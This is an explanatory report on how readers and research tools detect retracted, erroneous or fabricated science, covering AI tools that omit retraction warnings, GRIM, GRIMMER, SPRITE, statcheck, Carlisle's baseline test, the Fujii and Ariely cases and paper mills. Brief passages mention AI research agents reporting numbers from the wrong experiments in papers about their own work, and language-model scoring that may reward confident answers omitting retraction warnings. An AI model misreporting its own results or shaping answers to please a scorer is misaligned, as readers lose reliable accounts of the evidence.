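
NotebookLM works only from the documents a user uploads, so it could not have found out that the unstamped paper was retracted. ChatGPT could have searched the web but didn't. The stamped PDF was itself marked as retracted, but according to Tay, the stamp often doesn't affect the answer unless the user asks whether the paper is retracted. If a direct question is enough, the tool has read the stamp but lacks an instruction to mention it.

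Chauhan argues that the way developers evaluate AI research systems could make this worse. Some systems use another language model to score their outputs and decide which to develop further. If the scoring rewards confident, novel claims and gives no credit for noticing a retraction, it can favour answers that omit the warning. Chauhan proposes that systems be scored on how they handle retracted work but reports no test of the idea. The argument is plausible, since a warning usually makes an answer less confident.

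### Models from late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a systematic retest using models from late 2026. The newest models in the tests above date from around August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and Labenbacher and colleagues tested only free versions. Current models are much more capable and may search more often without being told to. More searching would help most with papers whose retraction is easy to find on the web, but would do little for a tool that can read only a stored PDF.

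The most recent evidence is two ChatGPT answers that McIntosh and Agrawal published in October 2026. When they asked whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, ChatGPT described Brian Wansink's study as peer-reviewed and "the most directly relevant", without mentioning its retraction. When they asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended the retracted 2015 immunology paper as the "one authoritative citation".

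McIntosh and Agrawal don't say which version of ChatGPT they used or whether it searched the web, and two chosen examples aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. But old training data is unlikely to explain the soy example, because the retraction was more than nine years old. Both questions also asked for trustworthy research, which gave ChatGPT more reason to check than most users' questions would.

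## Which reported numbers can simple arithmetic show to be impossible?

Readers who doubt a paper that hasn't been retracted can check its numbers. Some published averages, standard deviations and p-values are impossible, and a reader can prove this without seeing the data. In psychology, roughly half of the papers that researchers could test contained at least one such number. An impossible number proves that a paper contains an error, but it is only weak evidence of fraud because most such errors are probably honest mistakes.

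James Heathers, who helped invent several of the tests, explains many of them in a free guide, *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025). The guide starts with basic checks, such as whether percentages add up to 100, according to Motulsky's *Book Review*. It includes code so readers can run the tests themselves.

### Means

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the simplest test, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). Suppose 28 people rate their happiness in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a rounded mean of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the reported mean is impossible.

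A reader can test any other mean by taking the range of values that would round to it and multiplying both ends by the number of people. The total must lie between the two results. For a mean of 5.19 from 28 people, the range is 5.185 to 5.195, so the total must lie between 145.18 and 145.46. There is no whole number between these, so the mean is impossible.

GRIM becomes weaker as samples grow, because the possible means get closer together. A mean reported to two decimal places can have any of 100 endings, from .00 to .99, but a sample of n people (fewer than 100) can produce only n of them. An invented mean with a random ending therefore fails the test with probability 1 − n/100, which is 72% for 28 people and 10% for 90. With 100 or more people, the probability is zero. If a paper reports only one decimal place, the probability reaches zero at 10 people.

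Percentages are easier to test. The percentage of patients with a side effect is a mean of zeros and ones, and a percentage reported to one decimal place, such as 8.3%, is a proportion with three decimal places (0.083). GRIM therefore works on such percentages in groups of up to about 1,000. If the invented knee-pain trial of 120 patients had 60 in each group and reported nausea in 8.4% of the extract group, that figure would be wrong, because five patients out of 60 is 8.3% and six is 10.0%. In a group of 60, about 94% of randomly chosen percentages would fail the test.

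A failed GRIM test shows that a reported mean is impossible only if the test suits the data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five conditions: the scores are whole numbers, the mean is a simple average of them, the sample size is right, the number of decimal places is clear, and the authors rounded in the usual way. Critics often assume that a study recorded age in whole years, but the authors may have calculated it from dates of birth.

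Questionnaires often break the second condition, because each person's score may be an average of several questions. If our 28 people each answered three questions, the mean would be the sum of 84 answers divided by 84. Since 436/84 rounds to 5.19, the "impossible" mean would be possible. The calculation therefore has to use the sample size multiplied by the number of questions. With four questions that gives 112, and every mean reported to two decimals is possible, so the test can't detect an error. If the authors added up each person's answers instead of averaging them, every score would still be a whole number and the original sample size would apply.

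This point decided part of a dispute over experiments by Wisman and Shrira, who reported that men respond to the smell of sexually aroused women. A critic, Sakaluk, treated each man's attractiveness score as a single whole-number rating and found several means that looked impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and the larger denominator made some of the means possible.

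A dropped final zero can also change the result. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the authors rounded to one decimal place, because totals of 54 and 55 both give it. If they rounded to two places and their software dropped the final zero, the mean was 3.40, which no whole-number total gives.

Some means fail the arithmetic check by only a small margin. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group, reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 on a self-esteem scale. The nearest possible totals give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which should round up to 5.68 and 5.78. Cutting off the last digit instead of rounding would give the published figures. The journal later retracted the trial after critics raised concerns about its data and p-values, but these two means would have been weak evidence by themselves.

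### Standard deviations

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their mean. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, extended GRIM to SDs after listing the possible values for many small datasets and noticing that they followed repeating patterns. Allard later found a simpler way to run the test. The square of a whole number is also a whole number, so the squared scores must add up to a whole number too. The mean, the SD and the sample size (n) determine that sum:

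sum of squares = (n − 1) × SD² + n × mean²

Suppose a paper reports that ten people had a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.20. The second term is 10 × 3.50², or 122.5. Because of rounding, the true SD could be from 1.195 to 1.205, which puts the first term between about 12.85 and 13.07. The sum of squares must therefore be between about 135.35 and 135.57. No whole number lies in that range, so the SD is impossible.

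Allard's version also uses the fact that a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the sum of the scores and the sum of their squares must also be both odd or both even. If the paper had reported an SD of 1.22, the sum of squares could have been 136, which is even. But the ten scores add up to 35, which is odd, so an SD of 1.22 is impossible as well.

One of Allard's examples comes from a paper that critics examined during the investigation of Brian Wansink, the food researcher behind the retracted soy-label study. Eighteen people rated how guilty they felt about the amount they had eaten, with a reported mean of 3.44 and an SD of 2.47. If the ratings are whole numbers, they must add up to 62 to give that mean, and their squares must add up to 317 to give that SD. No set of ratings can do both, because a whole number and its square are either both even or both odd,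 so the two totals must be as well.

GRIMMER shares GRIM's assumptions and adds one about the formula for the SD. The calculations above divide by n − 1, as most researchers do, but some software divides by n. Dividing by n would put the sum of squares for our ten people between 136.78 and 137.02. That range includes 137, so the SD of 1.20 would be possible. The Wansink figures fail with either formula.

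Allard tested every combination of a sample size from 5 to 50, a mean from 1 to 7 and an SD from 0 to 4. GRIM ruled out 76% of the combinations and GRIMMER another 12%, which is about half of those that GRIM had passed. In a separate simulation, all 100,000 genuine samples of whole numbers passed both tests. False alarms therefore come from applying the tests to the wrong kind of data. Both tests are strongest for small samples and figures with many decimal places.

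For yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0, the mean nearly fixes the SD, and a test called DEBIT (descriptive binary test) compares the two. If the mean is p, then:

SD = √[n/(n − 1) × p × (1 − p)]

When yes/no data are coded as 1 and 0, the mean and sample size determine the SD, and the DEBIT test checks whether the reported SD matches. With a mean of 0.30 and 50 people, for example, the SD must be about 0.46. *DEBIT*, a guide to the free software package scrutiny, gives an example with a mean of 0.35, an SD of 0.18 and 20 people. Those three numbers can't all be right, because the SD should be about 0.49. DEBIT works in large samples, where GRIM doesn't, but few papers report an SD for yes/no data.

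### Rebuilding the data

A mean and an SD can pass these tests and still imply very strange data. In 2018, Heathers and colleagues proposed SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) to show what the data might have looked like. The program starts with a set of scores that has the reported mean. It then moves one score up and another down by the same amount, which changes the SD but not the mean, and repeats this until the SD also matches. Running it many times produces a range of possible datasets.

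Suppose 20 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 1.90 and an SD of 2.20. Both figures pass GRIM and GRIMMER, but only one set of answers fits them: 17 people answered 1 and three answered 7. Those answers would be odd for a question about how much people had enjoyed a meal, but believable for one about how often they smoked. With this mean, any larger SD would be impossible because nobody can score below 1 or above 7, but GRIMMER doesn't take those limits into account.

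Usually many datasets fit the reported statistics, and a person has to judge whether any of them look plausible. A strange dataset may also have an innocent explanation. The software package *rsprite2* provides SPRITE for spotting fabricated data and misreported figures, but also questions that nearly everyone answers at one end of the scale. Lortz (2025) developed a newer program, DISCOURSE, to help researchers choose which studies to repeat (*Advancing Replication Study Decision-Making with DISCOURSE*). It simulates datasets from published summary statistics when the raw data are unavailable. Both programs produce data that a study could have had, which may differ a lot from its actual data.

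### p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05. Psychologists usually report the p-value with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. A reader can recalculate the p-value from those two figures.

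Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01", meaning a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value for those figures is about .036. A one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, would halve it to .018. Neither value matches .01, so at least one of the three reported numbers is wrong.

A free program called statcheck looks for p-value errors across whole papers. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) explains that the program converts a paper to plain text and searches for results in the strict format of the American Psychological Association (APA). It then recalculates each p-value and flags any that don't match the reported value. A mismatch counts as "gross" if it changes whether the result is statistically significant.

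Statcheck allows for rounding. A paper might report "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", although a t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055. But the unrounded t could have been anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, and a t of 2.05 gives a p-value of .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

The statcheck program handles one-sided tests more crudely. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck*, gives the example "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The recalculated two-sided p-value is .06, so this is a gross inconsistency. A one-sided test would give about .03, which is consistent with the reported p < .05. The program treats the test as one-sided only if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears somewhere in the article, and it doesn't check that the term refers to the test in question.

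### How common are these errors?

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on published psychology papers and found 71 they could test. According to Allard, 36 of these, about half, reported at least one mean that was incompatible with the reported sample size.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals, and it found 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. The rates per article were higher partly because the typical article reported 11 results, any of which could be wrong. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had one of the lowest error rates per result but the highest share of papers with an error, 57.6%, because its papers reported so many tests.

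Some of the errors are trivial. The program counts "p = .000" as wrong, since a p-value can't be exactly zero, but readers understand it means a very small number.

Gross errors were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). Authors may check significant results less carefully, or journals may be more likely to publish papers in which a mistake has produced one. Some authors also cheat by rounding p-values down, which 20% of the psychologists in an earlier survey admitted to doing. The overall effect was small, with recalculation reducing the share of significant results from 76.6% to 74.4%.

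There is less evidence for medicine. Nuijten and colleagues cite a study of 44 medical articles in which 11.5% of 244 p-values were inconsistent, a rate similar to psychology's.

### How accurate is statcheck?

The argument over statcheck is about the results it misses and the correct results it flags. In the first validation, Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual check of 49 articles, and it found 67.5% of the results that the manual check had found. Most of the results it missed were in tables or had another number, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the p-value.

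Statcheck also flagged some correct p-values. Researchers who run many tests on the same data often adjust their p-values upwards, because with enough tests some will look significant by chance. If our t(28) = 2.20 example were one of five tests, a common correction would multiply its p-value of .036 by five and give .18. Statcheck would flag that as an error. Schmidt made this objection in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016).

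Nuijten and colleagues had argued that such corrections were rare, since only 0.3% of the articles in their sample contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of the best-known method. A follow-up by the developers, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), found that corrections were more common than that but did not explain the high error rates in psychology. It also found that statcheck flagged 85.3% to 100% of real inconsistencies (its sensitivity), depending on the settings, and passed 96% to 100% of correct results.

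Schmidt calculated a sensitivity of only 52% from the developers' own evaluation, as Böschen (2024) recounts in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*. The developers' figure is probably higher because it covers only results that statcheck managed to read. Nuijten later estimated that statcheck reads about 60% of results. If it flags 85% of the inconsistencies in those results, it catches about 51% of all inconsistencies.

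Böschen tested statcheck on 187 short made-up results, and it missed or misread many of them. It missed results with a semicolon in place of a comma, or with square brackets in place of round ones. When the test statistic had an unfamiliar one-letter name, statcheck usually treated it as a chi-square statistic and calculated the wrong p-value. Böschen has developed a rival program, and made-up examples can't show how often these failures happen in real papers. But they do show that typing errors can stop statcheck from detecting a result, and it gives no warning when that happens.

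When statcheck reports no errors, it may therefore have checked every result or almost none. Few journals outside psychology use APA format, so the second is likely there, and the program would probably find little to check in our knee-pain trial. A bachelor's thesis by Pleunes reports that a language model can pick out results in other formats.

False alarms can also embarrass honest authors, because statcheck's reports have appeared publicly on PubPeer. In Retraction Watch's *Statcheck response* (2016), the developers told critics that authors were free to comment on the reports and that the developers' publications had clearly noted the program's shortcomings.

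### Error or fraud?

If a reported number fails a test whose conditions hold, something in the paper must be wrong. The error could be in the number itself, the sample size or the description of the method. The arithmetic can't show which of these is wrong or how the mistake happened.

Our impossible mean of 5.19 could have several innocent causes. If one of the 28 people skipped the question and the authors didn't mention it, the mean came from 27 answers, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. Someone may have typed 5.19 instead of 5.18. The authors may also have weighted the answers, as survey researchers do when they count some people more heavily to match the wider population, and a weighted total needn't be a whole number.

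A typing error can also make a correct p-value look wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001" when the test statistic was really 12.03. The program would report a gross inconsistency, although the p-value and the conclusion are both right.

Honest mistakes are so common that an agent should not treat one inconsistency as a sign of fraud. Suppose 5% of papers were fabricated and all of them had an inconsistent p-value. If half of all papers had one, as in psychology, nine out of ten papers with an inconsistent p-value would be genuine. The abstract of Heathers's guide describes this kind of analysis as "designed to modify trust by evaluating research consistency", not as a way to find fraud.

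In an earlier study that Nuijten and colleagues cite, papers whose authors failed to share their data on request tended to have more reporting errors. This pattern could reflect misconduct or just careless record-keeping.

A typing error can explain one impossible mean but is unlikely to explain a dozen. When a whole table fails the check, the reader may have made a single wrong assumption, such as that each score came from one question. The case for fabrication is stronger when a paper has several unrelated problems, such as impossible means, wrong p-values and duplicated numbers, because no single misunderstanding would explain them all.

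In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, so they were not invented. Such a number can pass every test in this section, and the error can then be found only by checking the underlying records.

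Fabricated papers can also pass these checks. If a paper mill made up ten two-decimal means for groups of 60, with random decimal digits, GRIM would have an over 99% chance of catching at least one. But if it made up a spreadsheet of 120 patients and calculated the results with ordinary software, the means, SDs and p-values would all agree with one another. Researchers then have to look for data that are possible but suspicious. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026), for example, found that neighbouring numbers in genuine results tables fit together arithmetically more often than those in AI-fabricated ones. Other tests look for baseline tables or patient records that would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

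## Which statistical tests find data that are possible but too unlikely?

People who invent data seldom imitate chance well. Their numbers may all be possible, but the groups in a trial may be too alike, or the same values may keep recurring. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, devised the best-known test for such patterns. It needs only a trial's published averages and helped expose one of the largest frauds in medicine, but it also flags some honest trials and misses most trials with false data. Checking individual patients' records catches far more of these trials, but readers of a published paper rarely have those records.

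### Carlisle's method

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to treatment at random, so any difference between the groups before treatment is due to chance. Papers usually report the groups' baseline characteristics, such as age and weight, in their first table. A reader can calculate a p-value for each characteristic from the means, standard deviations and group sizes.

Suppose our invented knee-pain trial gives a mean age of 54.3 for the 60 patients on the extract and 54.2 for the 60 on the placebo, with an SD of 9 in both groups. The p-value is 0.95, meaning that about 95% of properly randomised trials would have a bigger age gap. That isn't suspicious by itself, because in honest trials the p-values for a continuous variable such as age spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one in 20 will be above 0.95.

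A forger is likely to make the groups look well matched on every characteristic, without realising that each pair of averages implies a p-value. If a table had ten independent p-values, the probability of all ten being above 0.8 by chance would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

Carlisle's method combines the p-values into one. Nick Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, explains the usual formula. It converts each p-value to a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. It then adds up the z-scores and divides by the square root of how many there are (k):

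Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

The last step converts Z back into a p-value. In Brown's example, the ten baseline p-values are .95, .84, .43, .75, .92, .87, .83, .79, .78 and .84. The combined p-value is .0018, so a properly randomised trial would produce groups this similar about once in 550 times. The first five alone give .02, a result that happens too often by chance to mean much.

The method also flags groups that are too different. That pattern may mean that the randomisation failed or that the table contains an error.

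### Why correlation matters

The figure of one in ten million holds only if the ten variables are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, all ten p-values would be above 0.8 whenever one was, so the probability of the whole set would be 0.2. Real baseline tables fall in between, because taller patients tend to weigh more and older ones tend to have higher blood pressure.

Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, calculated how correlation between variables affects a test that looks for groups that are too alike. The test should flag 5% of honest trials. The table shows how many it would flag if every pair of variables had the same correlation.

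| Correlation | 5 variables | 10 variables | 25 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 15% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 34% | 50% |

Readers can't easily correct for correlations between baseline variables, because a baseline table doesn't include them. They could assume the worst case, a perfect correlation, but then the test would almost never flag anything.

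Pooling many trials doesn't prevent false alarms from correlated variables either. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, simulated sets of 31 honest trials with 17 baseline variables each. The test wrongly rejected about 5% of the sets when the variables were uncorrelated, and 24% to 28% when the correlation was 0.5. They suggest testing one variable at a time across the trials, since the ages of patients in one trial are independent of the ages in another.

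### The Fujii case

Carlisle had done something similar in his first major investigation, of the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Fujii had published a long series of trials on preventing nausea and vomiting after surgery. *Punishing Misconduct* (Kale, Marcus and Oransky, 2026) reports that other researchers raised concerns in 2000, but Fujii defended the work, and a decade passed before journal editors began a joint investigation.

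In 2012 Carlisle published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials and concluded that chance was extremely unlikely to have produced the data. The analysis helped prompt an investigation by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, which examined 212 of Fujii's papers at the request of 23 journals. The society established that 172 contained fabricated data, including 126 that were entirely invented, and judged only three to be genuine.

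The evidence was so strong partly because Fujii had published so much. A single trial provides weaker evidence. Proschan and Shaw reanalysed one in which Fujii had divided 24 dogs into three groups and reported eight baseline measurements. They calculated the probability that two of the groups would be as similar as Fujii reported. It was about 0.001% if the measurements were independent and 14%, which is unremarkable, if they were perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of measurements, which Proschan and Shaw thought unrealistically high, the probability was still only 0.55%. They concluded that the trial deserved further investigation.

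Rounding may have made the two groups of dogs look more alike than they were. Four of the eight measurements had identical means in both groups, but the paper had rounded three of those to whole numbers. Two means reported as 5 could have been 4.6 and 5.4.

### A survey of 5,087 trials

*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) used the method to measure how common such patterns were in 5,087 trials published from 2000 to 2015 in six anaesthesia journals and two leading general medical journals. Of the 5,015 unretracted trials, 15.2% had a combined p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1, compared with the 10% expected from chance alone. Of the 72 retracted trials, 43% had one in that range.

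A stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000 flagged 82 unretracted trials, when chance alone would have produced about one at most. It flagged only eight of the 72 retracted trials, seven of them by Fujii. That low figure slightly understates how well the method detects bad data, because journals retract some trials for reasons unrelated to their data. Many of Joachim Boldt's retractions, for example, were for a lack of ethical approval.

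Brown opened three of the trials near the top of Carlisle's list for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found a likely innocent explanation for much of the oddity in each:

- A hepatitis trial reported two liver scores and their total. Carlisle had noted that the scores were correlated, but the calculation treated all three as independent. Leaving out the total changed the combined p-value from .00002 to .001.
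- An epilepsy trial gave a mean IQ of 92.0 for one group, which was far below the others. If the authors had meant to type 103.0, the p-value would match the .07 that they reported.
- A psoriasis trial labelled its SDs as standard errors, which are much smaller. Taken literally, the labels implied that patients' ages had an SD of about 80 years. Correcting the labels for age changed the combined p-value from .006 to .79.

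Brown chose trials with only two or three baseline variables, where one mistake can dominate the result, so these three trials may not be typical. But Carlisle had spent a lot of time on the data and still missed the mislabelled ages. A program that extracts numbers from tables could easily make the same mistake.

Rounding can also create false alarms. If our knee-pain trial reported a mean age of 54 in both groups, the p-value would be 1. The unrounded means might have been 53.6 and 54.4, which would give 0.63. Carlisle allows for this by calculating each p-value in two or three ways, including a simulation, and using the one closest to 0.5.

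Skewed data are a more disputed problem. Hospital stays are a typical example, since most are short and a few are very long. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, simulated trials without fraud and found that skewed data made the p-values spread unevenly. Later simulations by other researchers found little effect. Instead of assuming an even spread, *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compared p-values from suspect trials with those from a large number of authentic trials, which already reflect the usual effects of rounding and correlation.

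Carlisle's method doesn't suit characteristics with only two values, such as sex. If half of all patients are women, about 7% of honest trials with 60 patients in each group will have exactly the same number of women in both, which gives a p-value of 1. A continuous variable would almost never give that p-value. Tausk (2022), in *On the Incorrect Use of Carlisle's Method for Dichotomous Variables*, warns that the method's p-values for such characteristics can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

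### Testing thousands of trials

Even a perfect test would produce false alarms if used often enough. If 5,000 honest trials went through a test with a threshold of 0.001, about five would fail by chance. With a threshold of 0.05, about 250 would. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would reduce the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but the test would also miss more fabricated trials.

As with inconsistent p-values, how strongly a failed test suggests fraud also depends on the base rate, the share of trials that are fraudulent. If 100 of the 5,000 trials were fabricated and the test flagged ten of them at the 0.001 threshold, it would also flag about five honest trials by chance. About a third of the flagged trials would then be honest, and correlations and typing errors would add more.

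False alarms also become more likely when someone runs many tests on one paper. An honest trial put through 20 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Reporting only the failed test would make the trial look much more suspicious than it is, so the agent should also report how many tests it ran.

### What happened to the flagged trials?

By July 2019, journals had retracted at least ten of the trials flagged in the 2017 survey and corrected six, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* (2019). One of them was PREDIMED, a trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its baseline p-value was below 10⁻²¹, yet nobody suggested fraud. The researchers had made a mistake in randomising participants, and they republished the trial with similar conclusions after removing the erroneous data. A tiny p-value can therefore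 rule out chance without making fraud likely.

The editors of *Anesthesiology*, which had published 12 of the flagged papers, called Carlisle's article "ethically questionable" and said his method was not a valid way to detect fabrication. The journal later corrected one of the 12 papers. Its authors had reported wrong p-values and lost the original data.

Unusual baseline tables appear to be common throughout medicine. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) tested 568 trials that entered PubMed in February 2022. The groups were too different in 18.3% of trials and too similar in 7.9%, compared with the 5% expected by chance for each. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain about a fifth of these extreme results.

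The excess of trials with overly similar groups, the pattern most expected from a forger, was small. It disappeared when Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between the variables. The excess of trials with overly different groups shrank but remained even at a correlation of 0.8. Brown doubts that many forgers would invent groups that differ, since reviewers might notice. Much of what the survey found may therefore come from reporting errors and poor randomisation, but the study didn't examine individual trials closely enough to tell.

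### Digit tests

Some tests look only at the digits. Benford's law gives the expected frequency of each first digit (d) in many natural collections of numbers:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law predicts that about 30% of the numbers in a dataset should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The law works for data that range over several powers of ten, such as the populations of towns. It fails for most measurements in a clinical trial. For example, nearly all adults' heights in centimetres start with 1, and most of the ages in our knee-pain trial would start with 4, 5 or 6.

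Last digits are more useful. If a scale weighs people to the nearest 0.1 kg, the digit after the decimal point should be close to random. Among 120 patients, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 12 times, and usually between 6 and 18. Someone inventing weights may favour certain digits or avoid repeating a digit.

The last digits in genuine data are often unevenly distributed, though. A nurse may round blood pressure to the nearest 10, and a device may record only even numbers. When people estimate a value, a perfectly even spread of last digits would be suspicious. The test therefore requires knowing how the researchers took the measurements.

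Occasionally, published counts have a pattern so strong that a simple calculation shows how unlikely it is. In one trial that Carlisle examined, all 32 reported counts were even, such as 26 out of 100 patients with no nausea. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the probability of all 32 being even would be about one in four billion. Doubling every count from groups of 50 would produce the same pattern.

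### Checks on individual records

Individual participant data are the row-by-row records behind a study's averages. Recording 40 values for each of 120 patients produces 4,800 values, whereas the trial's baseline table may have only 20. Someone forging the records therefore has many more chances to make a mistake than someone forging only the table.

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) describes the checks he ran in ordinary spreadsheet software and a statistics program. He coloured cells by value so that repeats stood out, and plotted each column in its original order to find sequences that occurred twice. He checked the digits after the decimal point separately, because a forger may copy a column and change only the whole numbers. He then recalculated the averages and compared them with those in the manuscript.

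Dates offer another check. A patient can't have a follow-up visit before joining the trial, or attend on 30 February. Recruitment on a public holiday is possible but odd if the clinic was closed. Spreadsheet files may also contain traces of editing, such as leftover formulas, rows out of order, or the name of whoever last saved them.

Copied data can be hard to see. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, and its copied blocks became obvious only after he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. In another case, three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed, which could be found only by comparing the trials with each other.

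Repeated rows can have innocent explanations. Two patients may both be 54-year-old women with a pain score of 6. A match across many precise measurements is much harder to explain as coincidence, but a researcher could still have pasted the same rows twice by accident.

### The Ariely retraction

A recent psychology case shows what original data can reveal. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. The paper had nearly 1,000 citations, and its main finding was that people did better with evenly spaced deadlines than with ones they chose themselves.

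The economist Kyle Hyndman had asked Ariely for the data in 2006 and received them the next month. Two decades later, Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated one of the experiments and found that deadlines had a negligible effect. The journal's editor told Retraction Watch that the failed replication alone wasn't grounds to consider a retraction. But Hyndman and Bisin had also given the data to the team behind Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research.

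In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) examined the experiment that had failed to replicate, in which 60 students looked for errors in three documents. In the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 students had a "twin" who had corrected the same number of errors in each document. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart.

The original data also lacked other patterns found in the replication. Someone who is good at proofreading one document should be good at the next, and correlations between documents were 0.74 to 0.90 in the replication but only 0.03 to 0.27 in the original data. The students also estimated how many minutes they spent on each document. In the replication, 85% of these estimates were round numbers, compared with 11.7% in the original data, which is about what random last digits would give.

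The other experiment compared two sections of a course. Simonsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, worked out that the final grade was a simple average of five marks, with everyone given full marks for participation. This rule fitted every student in one section but only 36 of the 49 in the other, where the remaining 13 grades were off by whole numbers of points, such as 10 or 20. Twelve of the 13 changes favoured one of the original paper's findings, and that finding disappeared when the team reversed the changes.

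The changes left the section's average grade at 85.76, so checking that mean would not have revealed them. The statistical result in an earlier draft of the paper matched the recalculated grades, while the published result matched the altered ones. This helped the team conclude that someone had changed the grades after the authors first submitted the paper.

Wertenbroch, who according to the team never had access to the data, called the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" but wrote that he couldn't answer the questions from his records or memory. The file properties list Ariely as the last person to save the spreadsheets, but that doesn't establish who altered the data.

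### How much more do individual records reveal?

Carlisle's 2020 study is the best-known comparison of trials with and without individual participant data. It covers 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he was an editor, from February 2017 to March 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual participant data (44%), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%). He judged 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of those without to be "zombies", his term for trials fatally flawed by false data.

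Selection could explain some of this gap. Until early 2019, the journal requested spreadsheets only when a trial was already under suspicion. Carlisle had received 16 by then, and eight (50%) contained false data. The journal then began requesting them routinely for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most. After that, about 59 of 137 spreadsheets (43%) contained false data. If prior suspicion had caused most of the gap, the rate should have fallen much further.

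Comparing all submissions, with or without spreadsheets, avoids much of the selection problem. Carlisle found false data in 4% of trials before the change and 29% after it. Authors probably didn't suddenly start submitting false data seven times as often, so most of the increase likely came from having more spreadsheets to check.

The 44% figure doesn't measure how common false data are in trials generally. The routine requests went to authors in Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, and 34 of the 35 zombies found after the change came from those countries. Carlisle knew where each trial came from and acknowledges that this may have influenced his judgement. His definition of false data also included incorrect calculations, some of which were honest mistakes. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what the editors considered minor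 errors.

Carlisle's own baseline test would have missed most of these trials. Of the 73 with false data, 61 had a combined baseline p-value above 0.01, the threshold below which the *New England Journal of Medicine* starts an investigation.

Authors could submit a rejected trial to another journal. Carlisle found that journals later published 24 of the trials with false data, including 15 zombies. A research agent that retrieves one of those papers will usually see only the averages.

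## How are paper mills detected?

Paper mills produce papers in bulk, so investigators can often recognise their papers by shared features. These include bizarre phrases, wrong reagents, reused images, unlikely groups of authors and suspicious citations, all of which also occur in honest papers. Because most papers are honest, even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest papers than fraudulent ones.

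### How a mill works

A mill keeps its costs down by writing many papers to the same plan. The *BMJ* study *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, which flagged nearly one in ten cancer papers, describes templates of ready-made sentences in which the writer changes only the specialist terms. The mill then sells places on the author list, often to people who have never worked together.

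In the BuyTheBy advertisements that Richardson and colleagues collected, the median price fell from 788 US dollars for first author to 420 for fifth. Selling all five places at the median prices would bring in about 3,000 dollars. The researchers also cite an investigation in which a mill offered an editor that much per accepted paper, which would use up all the revenue. Mills that pay such bribes presumably charge more, and the most expensive first authorship in the dataset cost 5,631 dollars.

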